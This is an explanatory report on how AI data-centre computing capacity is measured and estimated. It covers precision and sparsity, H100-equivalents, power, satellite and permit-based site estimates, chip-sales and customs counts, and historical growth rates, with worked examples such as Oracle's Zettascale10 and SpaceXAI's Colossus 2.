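# Projections of computing capacity in large cloud and AI data centres

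## Units of computing capacity and what counts as one cluster

An AI data centre is a building, or a group of neighbouring buildings, that holds thousands of chips specialised for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, and the electricity supply, cooling and networking they need. Its computing capacity is how much arithmetic its chips can do per second. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle build many of the largest sites. These companies are called hyperscalers because they run very large cloud data centres. They use some of the capacity for their own products and rent some to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

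AI forecasters follow these numbers because computing is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Developers train a model by running one calculation on many chips at once, often for weeks or months, so the size of the largest cluster limits the size of the largest training run. The total number of chips limits how many experiments researchers can try and how many people can use the finished models. Much of the public data comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and hardware. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, if past trends held, the largest training run could use as much computing power as 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips within two years. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the world's stock of chips will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s.

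### Operations, precision and sparsity

Engineers measure computing speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is a single addition or multiplication. Computers store floating-point numbers as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. A petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second, an exaFLOP/s is 10^18, a zettaFLOP/s is 10^21 and a yottaFLOP/s is 10^24. A modern AI chip runs at a few petaFLOP/s, and the biggest clusters have reached the zettaFLOP/s range.

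A speed in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Scientific simulations often need 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over many steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, and AI developers have moved from 32 bits down to 8 or 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that, as a rough rule, halving the number of bits doubles a chip's speed, but that little room remains to reduce the number further.

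The rule that halving the length of the numbers doubles a chip's speed works well for short formats but poorly for long ones. Nvidia's published figures imply that the H100, a 2022 chip that is now the industry's yardstick, runs at 1.98 petaFLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and half that with 16-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers it reaches only 0.067 petaFLOP/s, about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed rather than the quarter expected under the rule.

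Nvidia's product page lists an 8-bit speed twice as high, 3.96 petaFLOP/s, because of sparsity. Many numbers in a trained neural network are close to zero, and a developer can sometimes set some of them to exactly zero without much harm. If two numbers in every group of four are zero, Nvidia's chips can skip them and finish the multiplication in half the time. The headline speeds are for data of this kind, and Nvidia notes in a footnote to the H100 data sheet that they are half as high without sparsity. Engineers call the doubled figure "sparse" and the ordinary one "dense".

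Dense 8-bit speed is the better guide to training because, as far as Epoch AI can tell, most leading developers train with 8-bit numbers and without sparsity. Halving the sparse speed does not always give the dense speed, though. For the GB300 NVL72, a newer system with 72 chips, Nvidia lists a 4-bit speed of 1,440 petaFLOP/s with sparsity and 1,080 without, so the dense figure is three quarters of the sparse one.

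### Peak performance and utilisation

Peak performance is the data-sheet speed multiplied by the number of chips. Real jobs fall short of it. Chips spend part of their time waiting for numbers to arrive from memory or from other chips, and hardware failures can force a long training run to stop and restart. Utilisation is the fraction of peak performance that a job achieves. The arithmetic done in a training run is then:

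operations = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

A developer that runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation performs about 6 × 10^26 operations, given a peak dense 8-bit speed of 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 7.8 million seconds in 90 days. At 30% utilisation, the same work would take 120 days. Public figures for capacity are nearly always peak figures because an outsider can calculate the peak from a chip count and a data sheet, while utilisation depends on the job and usually only the operator knows it.

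### H100-equivalents

Data centres contain many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents, or H100e. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database is:

H100e = total dense 8-bit peak performance ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s)

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a Google TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many dense 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

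The unit compares chips on a single measure and does not account for memory capacity, memory speed or the quality of the network between chips. Those properties matter a great deal when a finished model is answering users, so Epoch AI also publishes an Inference Performance Index for that work. The term "8-bit" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to floating-point numbers or integers. The GB300 system runs at 720 petaFLOP/s (sparse) on 8-bit floating-point numbers but at 24 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, so an analyst who read the wrong row of the data sheet would understate the machine's speed by a factor of 30.

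### Power

Companies often announce the size of a site in megawatts or gigawatts before they disclose anything about its chips. The figure can refer to either IT power or facility power. IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment draws, meaning the AI chips and the ordinary processors, memory and network gear around them. Facility power adds everything else the site uses, mainly for cooling and through losses in the electrical supply. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity reached the computing equipment.

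Operators usually report PUE as an average over a year. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, puts the average for data centres of 30 MW or more at 1.44. Planners care more about peak PUE, because a site must run even on the hottest day. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. On those assumptions, a site with 1 GW of facility power has about 830 MW for computing if a hyperscaler runs it and about 710 MW if another operator does.

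The data centre at Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses and whose chips Oracle owns, illustrates how facility power, IT power and computing capacity are related. Epoch AI's preferred estimate is 147 MW of facility power for each building, so eight buildings would draw about 1.18 GW. For the same campus, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100e as of November 2026. Facility power is therefore about 1.4 times IT power, and each H100e takes roughly 810 watts of IT power. An H100 can draw 700 watts for the chip alone, before counting the equipment around it. Abilene needs less power than a site filled with H100s would for the same computing capacity because its chips are newer, and leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Converting megawatts into computing capacity therefore requires knowing, or guessing, which generation of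 chip a site will hold.

### From one chip to the world total

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), a type originally designed for drawing images. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do similar work. A server is a machine that houses several chips. A typical H100 server holds eight, whereas Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 is a full rack of 72 GPUs connected so closely that software can treat them as one.

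Nvidia's product names make it easy to miscount GPUs. A GB200 "superchip" combines two GPUs with one CPU, and a GB200 NVL72 is a rack of 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. Epoch AI finds that when an industry source mentions "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips", it usually means 50,000 GPUs. The phrase would mean 100,000 GPUs if the number referred to superchips, and 3.6 million if it referred to racks.

A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can all work on one job. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* instead groups buildings into sites. It counts buildings as one site if they are near each other (within 10 km, as a rule of thumb) and share a hardware owner or operator, even if no network joins them. One site may therefore hold several clusters, and an operator can also link chips across several buildings or sites for a single job. The largest site in Epoch AI's data is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis,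 at 1,246 MW of IT power, though it is not necessarily the largest cluster.

The next unit above the site is a company's whole fleet, which an analyst can count by ownership or by use. Abilene belongs to Oracle's fleet by ownership and to OpenAI's by use, so adding the two fleets together would count its chips twice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* keeps separate figures for use for this reason. The largest unit is the world total, which Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* puts at about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Chips start running some time after they are sold because they must first be installed, and Epoch AI assumes a lag of one quarter.

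"Aggregate capacity" can mean the total for one cluster, one site, one fleet or the world. The choice matters for forecasts because these totals can grow at different rates. A company that builds ten medium-sized sites instead of one giant site adds just as much to the world total, but does little to increase the size of the largest possible training run unless it can connect the sites.

### Stock, additions and doubling times

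The stock is all the capacity installed so far. Additions are the capacity delivered in one period, such as a quarter. Reports of growth often give a doubling time for one or the other. If a quantity doubles every T months, it grows in a year by a factor of:

annual growth = 2^(12/T)

A doubling time of 7 months multiplies capacity by 3.3 each year, 9 months by 2.5, and 10 months by 2.3. These differences compound, so over four years a 7-month doubling time multiplies capacity by about 116 and a 10-month doubling time by about 28.

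The stock of computing capacity and the additions to it grow at the same rate only if that rate has been steady for some time. Suppose both have been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year and the stock is now 100. A year ago it was 40, so the past year's additions were 60. If companies add another 60 next year, additions will not have grown, but the stock will rise from 100 to 160. A slowdown in chip deliveries therefore shows up in additions well before it becomes obvious in the stock. Epoch AI's finding that capacity has doubled about every nine months since 2024 refers to quarterly additions.

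### A worked example: Oracle's Zettascale10

In October 2025, Oracle (2025) announced a cluster design with the name OCI Zettascale10 and advertised it at up to 16 zettaFLOP/s of peak performance, from up to 800,000 Nvidia GPUs. Oracle gave neither the precision nor the model of GPU. Simple division recovers the first of these:

16 × 10^21 FLOP/s ÷ 800,000 GPUs = 20 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 20 petaFLOP/s per GPU

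Nvidia rates the GB200 NVL72 at 1,440 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers and sparsity, or 20 petaFLOP/s for each of its 72 GPUs. At 8 bits the rating is 10 petaFLOP/s per GPU even with sparsity, so Oracle's total must be a sparse 4-bit figure. The German technology news site heise online likewise concluded in its report *Zettascale10* that Oracle had added up the 4-bit speeds.

The conversion to H100-equivalents starts from the rack's 8-bit rating of 720 petaFLOP/s. Halving that rating removes the gain from sparsity, and dividing by 72 leaves 5 petaFLOP/s per GPU. For 800,000 GPUs, the total is 4 zettaFLOP/s, a quarter of the advertised number. Dividing 4 × 10^21 by the H100's 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s gives about 2.02 million H100e. The same calculation at 16-bit precision gives 2 zettaFLOP/s.

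The 64-bit figure depends on which GPU Oracle meant. The 72-GPU GB200 system offers 2,880 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 operations per second), or 40 per GPU, so 800,000 GPUs would deliver 32 exaFLOP/s. heise online arrived at the same total and noted that the fastest conventional supercomputers manage one to three exaFLOP/s. But TechRadar's *Oracle claims to have the largest AI supercomputer in the cloud* matched the 20 petaFLOP/s to the GB300, which also reaches that speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025) describes how Nvidia gave up 64-bit speed in the GB300's generation to raise dense 4-bit speed. The 72-GPU GB300 system provides only 100 teraFLOP/s at 64 bits, so 800,000 of these GPUs would deliver about 1.1 exaFLOP/s.

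| Number format | Per GPU, GB200 | 800,000 GPUs, GB200 | Per GPU, GB300 | 800,000 GPUs, GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, sparse (as advertised) | 20 petaFLOP/s | 16 zettaFLOP/s | 20 petaFLOP/s | 16 zettaFLOP/s |
| 4-bit, dense | 10 petaFLOP/s | 8 zettaFLOP/s | 15 petaFLOP/s | 12 zettaFLOP/s |
| 8-bit, dense | 5 petaFLOP/s | 4 zettaFLOP/s | 5 petaFLOP/s | 4 zettaFLOP/s |
| 16-bit, dense | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 2 zettaFLOP/s | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 2 zettaFLOP/s |
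| 64-bit | 40 teraFLOP/s | 32 exaFLOP/s | 1.4 teraFLOP/s | 1.1 exaFLOP/s |

The dense 8-bit row is the same for both chips, which is one reason H100e makes a convenient unit here.

Changes in precision also distort comparisons over time. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle's H100 clusters offered up to 65 exaFLOP/s from 16,384 GPUs and that its coming cluster of 131,072 newer GPUs would offer 2.4 zettaFLOP/s. The first figure works out at about 4 petaFLOP/s per GPU, which is the H100's sparse 8-bit rating, while the second was for 4-bit numbers. The advertised speed rose about 37-fold, but at equal precision the increase was about 18-fold.

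Plans for Abilene, the flagship site for Zettascale10, have changed since the announcement. Oracle and OpenAI dropped an expansion there after long talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Oracle called reports about the site "false and incorrect" and pointed out that two of the eight buildings were already running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). O'Brien (2026) later reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that another customer had taken over the project. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* confirms that OpenAI gave up its plan to enlarge Abilene to 2.1 GW and that Microsoft took the adjacent 900 MW site.

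The original eight buildings went ahead. Their developer, Crusoe, has disclosed 50,000 GPUs per building, or 400,000 in all. At 5 petaFLOP/s each, the GPUs come to 1.01 million H100e. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 1.02 million for the operational site and half the maximum that Oracle advertised for a Zettascale10 cluster. Oracle still sells larger versions of its clusters and, in an undated post about its work with Nvidia, puts their peak at over 17 zettaFLOP/s, again without giving the precision.

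## How existing capacity is counted

Companies seldom disclose how many AI chips they own or where the chips are, so outsiders estimate capacity from other evidence. They can study a data centre through satellite images and building permits, divide a chipmaker's revenue by the price of its chips, or follow shipments through customs records. They can also add up what owners and governments choose to report. Epoch AI publishes estimates based on all of these. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images to model data centres, but it sells its results to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

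### Estimating one site at a time

Epoch AI finds most sites through company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media. Studying one site sometimes helps the researchers find another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in New Albany, Ohio, they came across buildings that belonged to Amazon and Microsoft. In another case, they knew only that Amazon was building somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They scanned satellite images for freshly cleared land and recognised the buildings because they looked like those at an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana.

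From above, an AI data centre looks much like a warehouse, except for the cooling units around it or on its roof, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less.

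Permits fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so local authorities usually require an air-quality permit that lists the number and size of a site's generators. Operators often install enough backup power to run the whole site, so analysts can use the permit to estimate the site's total power demand. But the largest AI sites increasingly have much less backup, so an estimate based only on generators would understate their demand.

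The next step is to turn the cooling equipment into an estimate of power. Almost all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, and the cooling system has to remove it. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. The formula is then:

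IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead is there because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and used a model to estimate their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute for the same towers. Engineers typically assume about 4.4 kW of cooling for every three gallons a minute, which gives 212 MW.

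### From power to chips

If the type and number of chips are known, Epoch AI can skip the cooling model and calculate IT power directly:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can seldom use it, because few owners publish chip counts. More often it has to work backwards from IT power:

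number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking inside each AI server. IT overhead is the same 1.14. For chips not made by Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. It then converts the number of chips to H100e in the usual way.

This calculation depends on which chips a site uses, and that is often an educated guess. Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was buying about a quarter before the site opened. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips. A wrong guess can change the estimate a great deal. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which uses Trainium2 chips, needs about 1,270 watts of IT power per H100e, while Abilene needs about 810. The same number of megawatts therefore provides over 50% more computing capacity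 at Abilene.

The calculation is on firmer ground at Colossus 2 in Memphis, because SpaceX disclosed chip counts in its S-1, the document that a US company files before it sells shares to the public. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* matches three phases in the filing to changes in satellite images:

| Phase | GPUs | Server power in the filing | IT power (× 1.14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about 110,000 GB200 | 210 MW | 239 MW |
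| April 2026 | 110,000 GB300 | 220 MW | 251 MW |
| June 2026 | at least 220,000 GB300 | over 400 MW | 456 MW |
| Total | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW |

At 5 petaFLOP/s each, 440,000 GPUs are equivalent to 1.11 million H100s. The cooling equipment implied about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, so the cooling model's estimate was within about 10% of the figure derived from the filing.

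Abilene has no such filing, but there are six estimates of its facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW per building. Some come from direct reports of capacity and others from the cooling and chip models. Epoch AI compared them and chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and the most consistent with the rest. The range for all eight buildings is 1.1 to 1.5 GW, so even at one of the best-documented sites in the world, the total varies by about 400 MW depending on the source.

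### How wrong the site estimates can be

Specifications for cooling products suggest that a unit's true capacity could be double or half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It has obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly exact in both. Where it had another figure for comparison, such as one based on a chip count, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that figure. The errors were larger at first, and Epoch AI then adjusted the model using the same reference data, so these checks probably make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

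The worst mistake Epoch AI describes came from misidentifying cooling equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the large fans of air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, which remove more heat, and so estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that figure was unrealistic for a building of that size, but a smaller error of the same kind would be harder to notice.

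Some buildings lack the visible equipment that the model relies on. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one such building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The Federation of American Scientists notes that water-cooled chillers usually sit indoors, and that operators in hot, dry countries may put substations indoors too. Its report also describes an objection that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz raised in late 2024, that satellite images reveal little about the type of chip, the number of chips or the power they draw. The report acknowledges that satellites cannot see GPUs, but argues that the images can be used to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the assessment is not fully independent. Heim and Pilz's objection still holds for chips, because the images give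 a range for power, while estimates of the type and number of chips depend on permits, filings and knowledge of who bought which chips.

Rankings also depend on where one site ends and the next begins. *Data Centers 2026*, a review of the largest campuses, ranks Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus, Ohio, in the top two. Each cluster combines several campuses and serves ordinary cloud customers as well as AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that the Columbus cluster exceeds 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW is for AI. As a rule of thumb, Epoch AI counts campuses more than 10 km apart as separate sites.

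### Counting chips from company accounts

Counting chips sold avoids having to find buildings. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing hardware. It splits that revenue among chip models, based mostly on what Nvidia's managers tell investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

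The estimated number of chips is sensitive to the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025 to the Hopper generation, the H100 and H200. That would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on such estimates when he disclosed that the company had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs outside China, for $100 billion. Epoch AI's full model gives 4.3 million. For the newer Blackwell generation, Huang gave a figure of 6 million GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, so the comparable figure is 3 million. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million, about 15% less.

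Google does not report how many TPUs it buys, so the number is estimated from the sales of its supplier, Broadcom. Broadcom sold about $20 billion of AI chips and networking parts in its 2025 financial year. Roughly 65% of that was for custom AI processors, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of those, or around $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit margin, which gives a price of about $12,000 for a TPUv7. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same spending would have bought 50% more chips.

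Such estimates can be very inaccurate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. It had used satellite images and company statements to estimate the number at two large sites used by Anthropic, then guessed what share of all Trainium2 chips those sites held. A month later Amazon disclosed that the total was just over 1.4 million, so the estimate had been about 1.8 times the actual number. There is no comparable disclosure for Huawei, and estimates of its 2025 production range from 200,000 chips (the US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (SemiAnalysis).

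In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales, the top is about twice the bottom. Nvidia's chips make up over 60% of the total, and Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which limits the effect of errors in the others. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, with the chips alone drawing over 10 GW. The model then used Nvidia accounts that ran only to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* includes sales through the end of 2025 and gives a total of 20.2 million.

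These totals cover all chips delivered to customers, including those not yet switched on and those since retired. Epoch AI expects the retired chips to have little effect on the totals because most of the stock is new.

### Following chips across borders

Sales figures give little information about which country the chips end up in. Customs records can help, because most AI chips cross a border between the factory and the data centre. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database, launched in October 2026, that combines customs records from around the world with estimates of domestic production. According to the database, 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

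Trade statistics do not count AI chips separately, because importers declare goods under numeric codes and no code covers only those chips. *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), from the trade-data service OEC, uses the code for processors and controllers as a stand-in for AI chips, and a code for data-processing machines for servers. World imports under the processor code were $304 billion in 2023. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware in roughly the same year was $39 billion, so most of those imports must have been processors for phones, personal computers, cars and other products.

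A chip also changes category in trade statistics when it is built into a server, so a country that imports finished machines can appear to import few chips. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calculates that net US chip imports must equal around 15% of world production. Official figures show chip imports of only $40 billion, or 3% of the world total. In Asia, some chips are counted twice. The United Nations treats Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip that passes through Hong Kong on its way to the mainland is added to world exports each time it is shipped.

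Counts of existing capacity can also miss smuggled chips, though trade records sometimes reveal them. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion to China. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling into China by all routes totalled 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total.

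A chip's location is also a poor guide to who uses it. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only hardware physically moved into China, but Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US export rules generally permit. Some chips are not in use anywhere. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so that stockpile equals roughly 3% of all capacity sold worldwide by the end of 2025. It would be included in sales figures and Hong Kong's import figures but not in counts of working data centres.

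### Voluntary lists and official totals

The Top500, the oldest public list of large computers, has ranked supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Owners run a standard test called Linpack, in which the machine solves a very large set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers, and submit the result. The Top500 therefore reports measured speed, whereas nearly every other source discussed here reports a theoretical peak. Participation is voluntary, and most of the largest AI clusters are absent because a company gains little from pausing a valuable machine to run the test and revealing the result to competitors.

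The 64-bit test would understate the capacity of AI clusters even if every owner took part. The 330,000 GB300 GPUs in SpaceX's filing have a combined 8-bit peak equal to that of about 830,000 H100s. Their 64-bit peak is about 0.46 exaFLOP/s, less than that of the fastest conventional supercomputers.

Before it started using satellite images, Epoch AI compiled a list of GPU clusters, mainly from company disclosures and press reports. The list has more than 500 entries and goes back further than the site database, but in March 2025 it covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity. Epoch AI used it to calculate that the United States had about three-quarters of cluster performance in May 2025 and China 15%. The American share is close to the one from customs records, but the Chinese share is one and a half times as large. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the list's Chinese figures as lower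 bounds because they include only verified systems. China's share could still be below 15%, because the list also leaves out most of the chips in other countries.

China's government publishes a national total for computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the total for June 2025, released at the China Computing Power Conference, was 788 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision. An H100 reaches about 0.99 petaFLOP/s at that precision, so the total is equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOP/s by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100s.

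Epoch AI's estimates imply about twice as much, since 660,000 smuggled H100e would be a third of a total of about 2 million. Official statistics may well leave out smuggled chips, but subtracting them still leaves 1.3 million. The rest of the gap could come from private clusters that the government does not count, chips not yet installed, or errors in Epoch AI's figures. Outsiders cannot tell which without a breakdown of the official total by site or chip.

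### Coverage, delay and double counting

| Method | Coverage | Delay | Main risk of miscounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site research | 46% of world capacity (90% interval 30–79%) | Weeks to months after a change on the ground | Wrong cooling type or chip model; hidden or small sites |
| Chip sales | Large majority of chips; some smaller makers missing | Months after each quarter ends | Stored and retired chips still count |
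| Customs records | Declared trade, plus estimates of domestic production | Monthly in some countries; years for some world databases | Re-exported goods count twice; codes mix AI chips with other goods |
| Voluntary lists | 10–20% for Epoch AI's cluster list in March 2025 | Whenever owners disclose | Expansions of one cluster can look like new clusters |
| China's official total | Unknown | Several months | No public breakdown to check |

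The 46% figure comes from comparing two of these methods. Epoch AI divides the total capacity of the sites in its database by that of all the chips that companies had sold up to three months earlier, to allow time for installation. At the end of March 2026, known sites had 5.2 million H100e, or 26% of the 20.2 million sold. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% across 86 sites in September, and Epoch AI gives 46% as of 3 December.

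Much of the missing half is outside the database's intended scope. The database concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and on the United States. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 MW of IT power when a site is complete. Many smaller data centres fall below that threshold, and together they could hold a lot of chips. Others are obscure or have no cooling equipment visible to satellites. Chips in warehouses also lower the coverage figure, because they count as sold but are not at a working site. The interval of 30% to 79% is wide because both numbers used to calculate coverage are uncertain.

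Coverage has also risen quickly. In November 2025 the database held 13 sites with a combined 2.5 million H100e, about 15% of the world total at the time. By late November 2026 it held 99 sites. Part of that increase came from new construction and part from Epoch AI finding existing buildings, so the database's combined capacity is a poor measure of growth. The record for the largest single site is less affected, because Epoch AI looks for the biggest sites first.

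The methods partly depend on each other. Epoch AI uses its chip-ownership data to guess which chips a site contains, and uses its site research to estimate how many chips SpaceXAI and Amazon own. It tries to avoid circular reasoning by relying only on the independent parts of each dataset. Still, agreement between the two databases is weaker evidence than agreement with a company filing, and a single outside figure can change the estimates considerably, as Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2 did.

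### The largest site and the world stock in late 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100e and 1,246 MW of IT power. Abilene came next by computing capacity with 1.02 million H100e, followed by New Carlisle with 818,000, Meta's Prometheus with 770,000 and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta with 769,000. On 6 November, Epoch AI's ranking by power still listed Colossus 2 at its June level of 946 MW and put New Carlisle first. Dividing and multiplying the 1,246 MW estimate by the usual factor of 1.4 gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW. The chip counts in SpaceX's filing make the bottom of that range unlikely.

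The best-supported figure for the world stock is still the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, but it is almost a year old. The site database, whose 99 sites have 15.7 GW of IT power, allows a rough update. If the smaller sites deliver as much computing per watt as the five largest do on average, all 99 hold about 17 million H100e. If they do only as well as New Carlisle, the total is nearer 14 million. Dividing by the 46% coverage figure gives a world stock of 30 to 37 million H100e in operation, of which Colossus 2 would be 4–5%. Uncertainty in the coverage figure widens the range to between 17 million and nearly 60 million, though sales through 2025 had probably already passed the lower figure.

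## How fast capacity has grown, by each measure

Most forecasts of computing capacity extend a past growth rate, so their results depend heavily on the rate chosen. Published rates for recent years range from about 2.3 to 6 times a year, mostly because researchers measured different things over different years. They disagree much less about how many chips exist.

### Growth before the AI boom

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *Science* in 2011 that the world's general-purpose computing capacity grew more slowly between 1986 and 2007, by 58% a year. They counted computers of every kind, and most of the capacity was in personal computers rather than data centres.

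*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Benhari and colleagues in which the speed of the fastest machine on the Top500 list grew by a factor of 1.45 a year between 1994 and 2023. That rate looks too low for the whole period. On the Top500's own lists, the top speed rose from about 0.17 teraFLOP/s in late 1994 to 1,194 petaFLOP/s in 2023, or by a factor of roughly 1.7 a year. The cited rate fits the last ten years of the period much better, since the top speed was about 34 petaFLOP/s in 2013 and grew by a factor of 1.43 a year from 2013 to 2023.

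In a 2020 paper in Science, Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated that the workload of the world's data centres rose 6.5-fold between 2010 and 2018, or about 26% a year, while their electricity use rose by only 6% in total. Servers became more efficient, and operators moved work from small, half-idle server rooms to large cloud sites. As a result, energy per unit of work fell by about 20% a year, almost offsetting the growth in work. AI data centres have also become more efficient, but their computing capacity has grown much faster than their efficiency, so their power demand has risen sharply.

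### Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025

The most detailed study of growth in the AI era is by Pilz and colleagues, who built the list of GPU clusters that Epoch AI now maintains. They counted a system as an AI supercomputer if it stood on a single campus, used chips suited to AI and, when it started running, had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system. They found 501 such systems from 2019 to early 2025, and another 225 from earlier years.

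They did not use all of these to measure growth. They kept 389 systems from 2019 onwards that they were confident were real and running, then picked out the 57 that had ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they first started. The growth rates come from regressions on those 57:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Peak performance (16-bit) | 2.5 times | 2.4–2.7 |
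| Number of chips | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.8 |
| Performance per chip | 1.6 times | 1.5–1.7 |
| Facility power | 2.0 times | 1.6–2.2 |
| Performance per watt | 1.34 times | 1.25–1.43 |
| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9 times | 1.8–2.1 |

The rows are fairly consistent with each other. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, which multiplies to 2.56, so about half of the growth came from buying more chips and half from buying better ones. The growth factors for power and performance per watt multiply to 2.7, slightly above the measured 2.5 but within the uncertainty. Dividing performance growth by cost growth shows that a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing each year.

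The 1.6-fold annual gain in performance per chip exceeds the 1.38-fold gain that Pilz and colleagues estimate for AI chips in general at 16 bits. The biggest clusters tend to use the best chips available. During the study period their owners moved from Nvidia's V100 to the A100 and then the H100, and most of the improvement in energy efficiency came with those changes. Better cooling and power supply added less than 5% a year.

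Comparing only the first and last record-holders gives growth of about 1.9 times a year, lower than the regression's 2.5. In January 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 V100s, which drew 13 MW and cost about $200 million. In March 2025 it was Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips, about 300 MW and an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion. Colossus had a little over 50 times Summit's performance. The regression gives a higher rate because Summit was unusually large for its time. Pilz and colleagues found several other machines from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend, and they acknowledge that including them would probably have lowered the growth rate for chip numbers.

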